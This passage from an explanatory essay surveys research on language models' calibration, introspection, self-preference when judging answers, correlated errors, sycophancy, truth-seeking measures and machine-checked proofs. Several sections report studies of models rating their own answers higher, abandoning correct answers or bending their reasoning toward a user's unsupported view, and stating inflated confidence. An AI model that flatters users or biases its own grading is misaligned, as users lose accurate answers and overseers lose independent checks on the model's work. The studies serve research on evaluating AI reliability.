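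Noise can produce this pattern without anything like vanity. If confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, it will fall less than accuracy does when questions get harder, so it will be too high for hard questions and too low for easy ones. A user could recalibrate a model's confidence as Roush proposed for people, but she would need a separate track record for each level of difficulty.

For some models, the stated confidence is almost worthless. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small models of 3 to 9 billion parameters state nearly the highest possible confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. But a model may contain a better estimate than the one it states. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a simple probe can extract well-calibrated information about accuracy from a model's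 internal numbers. In the high-dimensional space of these numbers, a quantity such as confidence can correspond to a direction. The directions for accuracy and stated confidence were almost at right angles, which suggests that the models compute the two largely separately. Using the internal estimate to adjust the stated confidence made the calibration error four to seven times smaller. People with access to the model's internals made this correction, whereas the overconfident witness to a murder had to correct herself.

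### Whether models can report their own internal states

A model's descriptions of its own workings are hard to test by conversation, because it was trained on many people's descriptions of their own thoughts and can imitate them. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, therefore changed a model's internal state and checked whether its reports changed too. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded the internal activity that a word such as "bread" produces and subtracted the average activity for other words. He then added the difference to the model's activity while asking whether it detected an "injected thought" and, if so, what the thought was about.

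At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injection and named the right concept in about 20% of trials. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before naming the concept, since otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own text. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released Claude models claimed to detect one. Injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 answer yes more often to unrelated questions whose answer was no. So some of its reports do depend on its internal state, but Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable".

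Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen reported an injection in up to 53.9% of trials, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 13.9%. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", whatever the researchers had injected. Qwen seemed to detect that something had been injected without detecting what it was, and then to guess a default answer. If the detection had been sensitive to the content, the wrong guesses should at least have resembled the right answers.

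Even the detection needs careful controls. At many layers, Qwen was just as likely to say that another model had received an injection, which it had no way of knowing, as to say that it had received one itself. At one of the better settings, it agreed in 29% of trials that it now felt as if it had hands. It still said yes more often at that setting when asked whether it had received an injection, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that some of the detection is real.

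Training strongly affects what a model reports. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) compared versions of Gemma 3 27B. Before its developers trained it to be an assistant, the model claimed to detect an injection in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. The finished assistant raised no false alarms but detected only 10.8% of injections. Disabling the part of its internal activity that leads it to refuse requests raised detection to 63.8% and false alarms to 7.3%. Giving a model something to read can have a similar effect. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues studied a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters that almost always denied injections. When they gave it a document arguing that AI systems can introspect, detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. A model's denial that anything unusual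 is happening inside it may therefore be poor evidence too.

In other tests the models showed no special knowledge of themselves. A setting called temperature controls how random a model's word choices are. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes an experiment in which models wrote a sentence and then estimated their own temperature. When told to write a "crazy" sentence, they generally reported a high temperature whatever the setting was, and a different model that read the same text guessed just as accurately. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers injected models with states that the paper identifies with pain. These states changed the models' behaviour, and researchers could train a model to name them without error. Without such training, the models reported them no more often than in matched control trials, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. The survey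 *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that models can have privileged access to their own states, but only in some tasks, and not reliably.

### Whether models favour their own answers

Developers and researchers now often use language models to grade model answers, since there are too many for people to read. Sometimes a model grades its own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight current models answer 620 medical questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model wrote which. This let the researchers compare the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it.

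All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The figure was 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B, which wrote the weakest answers. Claude Opus 5 came fourth with 0.97 places, which may understate its bias. The other judges already ranked its answers about second on average, so it could raise them by only about one place, and it ranked them above 99.4% of competing answers.

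Showing the judges which model had written each answer reduced the average bias slightly, by 0.09 places on the questions tested, so the preference mostly doesn't depend on seeing a name. It could come from favoring a familiar style, or from using the same beliefs to write an answer and to judge it. If a model has wrongly learned that a certain drug is the best treatment, it will recommend that drug and also rank highly any answer that recommends it. Its ranking is then not an independent check on its answer, even if it doesn't favor answers because they are its own. The study's blinded review by physicians could show which judges were right, but it is not yet complete.

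There is evidence that much of models' apparent preference for their own answers is ordinary bad judgement. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) measured how likely a model was to vote for its own answer when it was the worse of two, then repeated the measurement with an equally bad answer from another model in its place. On a reading test, Llama 4 Scout's average probability of voting for its own wrong answers was 35.3%, only 6.5 percentage points higher than for other models' wrong answers. Across 16 models, most of them older, bad judgement of this kind accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference measured in earlier experiments.

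The two studies are compatible. Roytburg and colleagues compared how one judge treats different authors, whereas Ansari and colleagues compared how different judges treat the same author. A judge that favours any answer containing a certain mistake will look fair in the first comparison if other models make that mistake too, but it will look biased in the second whenever the other judges detect the mistake.

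In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed differences in writing style by having ten models each choose 20 sentences for a story from the same ready-made list of 200. Each model then rated all the selections on a seven-point scale. Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points higher than those of other models, but nearly every other judge also rated its selections highly. Once Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything similar scores, no preference for a judge's own selections remained.

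They next told each judge, sometimes falsely, that a selection was "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". The first label raised the average rating by about 0.4 points compared with the second, whoever had made the selection, and all ten judges shifted in this direction. Here the judges did favour an opinion just because they were told it was their own, which the principle of impartiality forbids. In Ansari and colleagues' study, real names had no such effect, perhaps because a model connects a product name with itself less readily than the word "your". A third study, *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), found that the bias persists when judges work through a detailed checklist and is stronger for outputs they recognise as their own.

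### Whether agreement between models is evidence

A user who doesn't trust one model's assessment of itself can ask several models. If 15 advisers are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority of them will be right more than 99% of the time. Language models fall far short of this because they learn from much the same text and make many of the same mistakes.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of multiple-choice questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and the study infers that the group as a whole "knows" the answers. That inference seems too generous, because 15 people guessing at random among four options would produce at least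 one right answer on 98.7% of questions. Without an answer key, a user also can't tell which model is right on a given question or which is best overall.

Language models often make the same mistakes, and better models may make this problem worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they would have chosen the same wrong option a third of the time if each had picked independently and at random. They actually agreed substantially more often, up to 97% of the time for two closely related Llama models. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, and models from the same developer also tended to agree more. Agreement between models should therefore count for less than agreement between equally accurate advisers with separate sources.

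A debate could do better than a vote, because a model that has the right answer can give reasons for it. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a forum post from a research fellowship at Anthropic, offers some encouraging evidence. It tested about a dozen ways of using language models to grade answers to hard conceptual questions, and one based on debate stood out, with a correlation of 0.595 with human ratings. But that correlation measures agreement with people, who may share the models' mistakes, since the models learned from what people wrote.

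Testing whether debate makes models more accurate or only more alike requires asking questions with known answers and counting how many models switch from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong. Both kinds of switch bring the models closer to agreement, and Aumann's theorem doesn't help here because it guarantees only agreement, not truth. The risk of losing accuracy is greatest when most of the models share a mistake. If only one model has the right answer, it will abandon that answer if it considers how many models disagree rather than their reasons.

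### Giving way to a user

A model can also conform to its user by withdrawing a correct answer when the user objects without giving a reason. Researchers call this sycophancy. It resembles conciliationism, but a conciliationist revises a belief only as far as the other person's reliability warrants.

Suppose a question has two possible answers. A model is right 90% of the time on such questions and a user 60% of the time, independently of each other. If they disagree, either the model is right and the user wrong (probability 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36) or the user is right and the model wrong (probability 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06). Given that they disagree, the model is right with probability 0.36/0.42, or about 86%. Its confidence should therefore fall from 90% to about 86%, and it should keep its answer. It should give up the answer only if it has evidence that the user is more reliable than it is. A user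 who objects only after looking up the answer deserves much more weight, but the model can't tell from a bare "Are you sure?" whether she has looked it up.

The forum post describes a less visible form. In its experiment, models answered questions with two possible answers, where the false answer was easier to justify, and a user supported the false answer without explaining why. The models then did worse and were less likely to mention the considerations for the true answer, which were better but harder to think of. So the user's opinion may have affected what the models considered, and not just what they were willing to state. The post adds that a model might still have processed those considerations without writing them down.

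This is harder to correct than a model working out the answer and then deferring to the user at the end of a conversation, because in that case someone else can still read the original reasoning. If the user's view shapes the reasoning from the start, the written argument will seem to support that view independently. The user may then become more confident because of a conclusion she supplied herself, much as Roxanne did with her petrol gauge.

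### Truth-seeking as a design aim

Some developers have made truth-seeking an explicit goal. Elon Musk's company xAI, for example, presents it as an aim of its Grok models. But calling a system truth-seeking doesn't specify how to test whether it is, and a system that sincerely reports its beliefs may still not seek the truth.

The forum post illustrates this with an imaginary language model from 1543, trained mostly on church texts, that is asked whether the earth goes round the sun, as Copernicus claims. If the model thinks Copernicus is probably right but says he is wrong to avoid angering a clergyman, it is dishonest. If it says he is wrong because it trusts the Pope, who rejects the claim, it is honest but not truth-seeking. A truth-seeking model would reason that astronomical observations are a better guide than the Pope, and would check which theory predicts new observations. The post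 therefore defines truth-seeking as a model's ability to use reasoning to challenge the beliefs it acquired in training.

This leaves open when a model should challenge its beliefs, since doing so everywhere would be as bad as never doing it. The post's answer is to list seven failures that a truth-seeking model avoids:

- hiding confusion about basic concepts behind technical detail
- avoiding conclusions that might offend someone
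- repeating common wisdom
- confirmation bias, or revising beliefs towards what one already thought
- sycophancy
- holding inconsistent beliefs
- writing so vaguely that nothing could prove one wrong.

The post proposes workable measures for six of these, some of which go much further beyond the model's own judgement than others. The test for confirmation bias uses the rule that a reasoner's present credence should equal the average credence it expects to have later. A model breaks this rule if its initial credence predicts which way its reasoning will move that credence. The consistency test measures how well a second model can predict one of the first model's answers from its other answers. Neither test requires anyone to know the right answers, which makes them easy to run, but a reasoner with consistent false beliefs could pass both, as would the theory that wrongly includes the inconsistency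 of Peano arithmetic among its axioms.

Human ratings, which come from outside the model, are a check on the first three failures, but a rater can share the model's confusion or prefer its common wisdom. The consistency scores were also strongly correlated with votes on LMArena, a website where people choose between the answers of different models, but popular answers are not necessarily accurate either.

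Forecasting is the clearest outside check, because forecasts can be compared with what happened. The post reports Brier scores between 0.20 and 0.27 for its models (lower is better). Always answering 0.5 would score 0.25, and a crowd of human forecasters scored 0.15. Training a model with the Brier score as its reward improved its forecasts. But training on one measure of truth-seeking often left the others unchanged or made them worse, and training on measures other than the Brier score did not make forecasts more accurate. Vagueness was the only failure without a usable measure. One attempted measure tested whether an answer helps another model predict facts found on the web, but the results depended too much on which model did the predicting.

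The post describes its findings as preliminary. If they are correct, truth-seeking may be several separate abilities, and a developer who improves the ones that are easy to measure can't assume that the others will improve too.

### Proofs that a machine can check

Mathematical claims can be checked independently without waiting for events. A mathematician or a language model can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program then verifies that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The result doesn't depend on how confident the model was, how well it wrote or how many other models agreed.

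In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI said that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. OpenAI was right to distinguish the two groups, because the same model wrote both and may have been equally confident in both.

A program can check a formal proof, but people still have to check that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims in words. If a definition is wrong, the formal version of a famous conjecture can be trivial to prove, even though the proof is valid. People also have to trust the axioms and the checking program, but these are the same for every proof, so mathematicians can examine them once.

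Readers have to check the manuscripts without formal proofs. A language model could do this much faster than mathematicians can, and it might find many mistakes. But a model trained on the same text as the one that wrote the manuscript is more likely to accept the same wrong step, and a model checking its own manuscript may also rate the argument higher than other readers would. A step that such a model rejects is worth a second look, but its approval is much weaker evidence than the approval of a reader who makes different mistakes.
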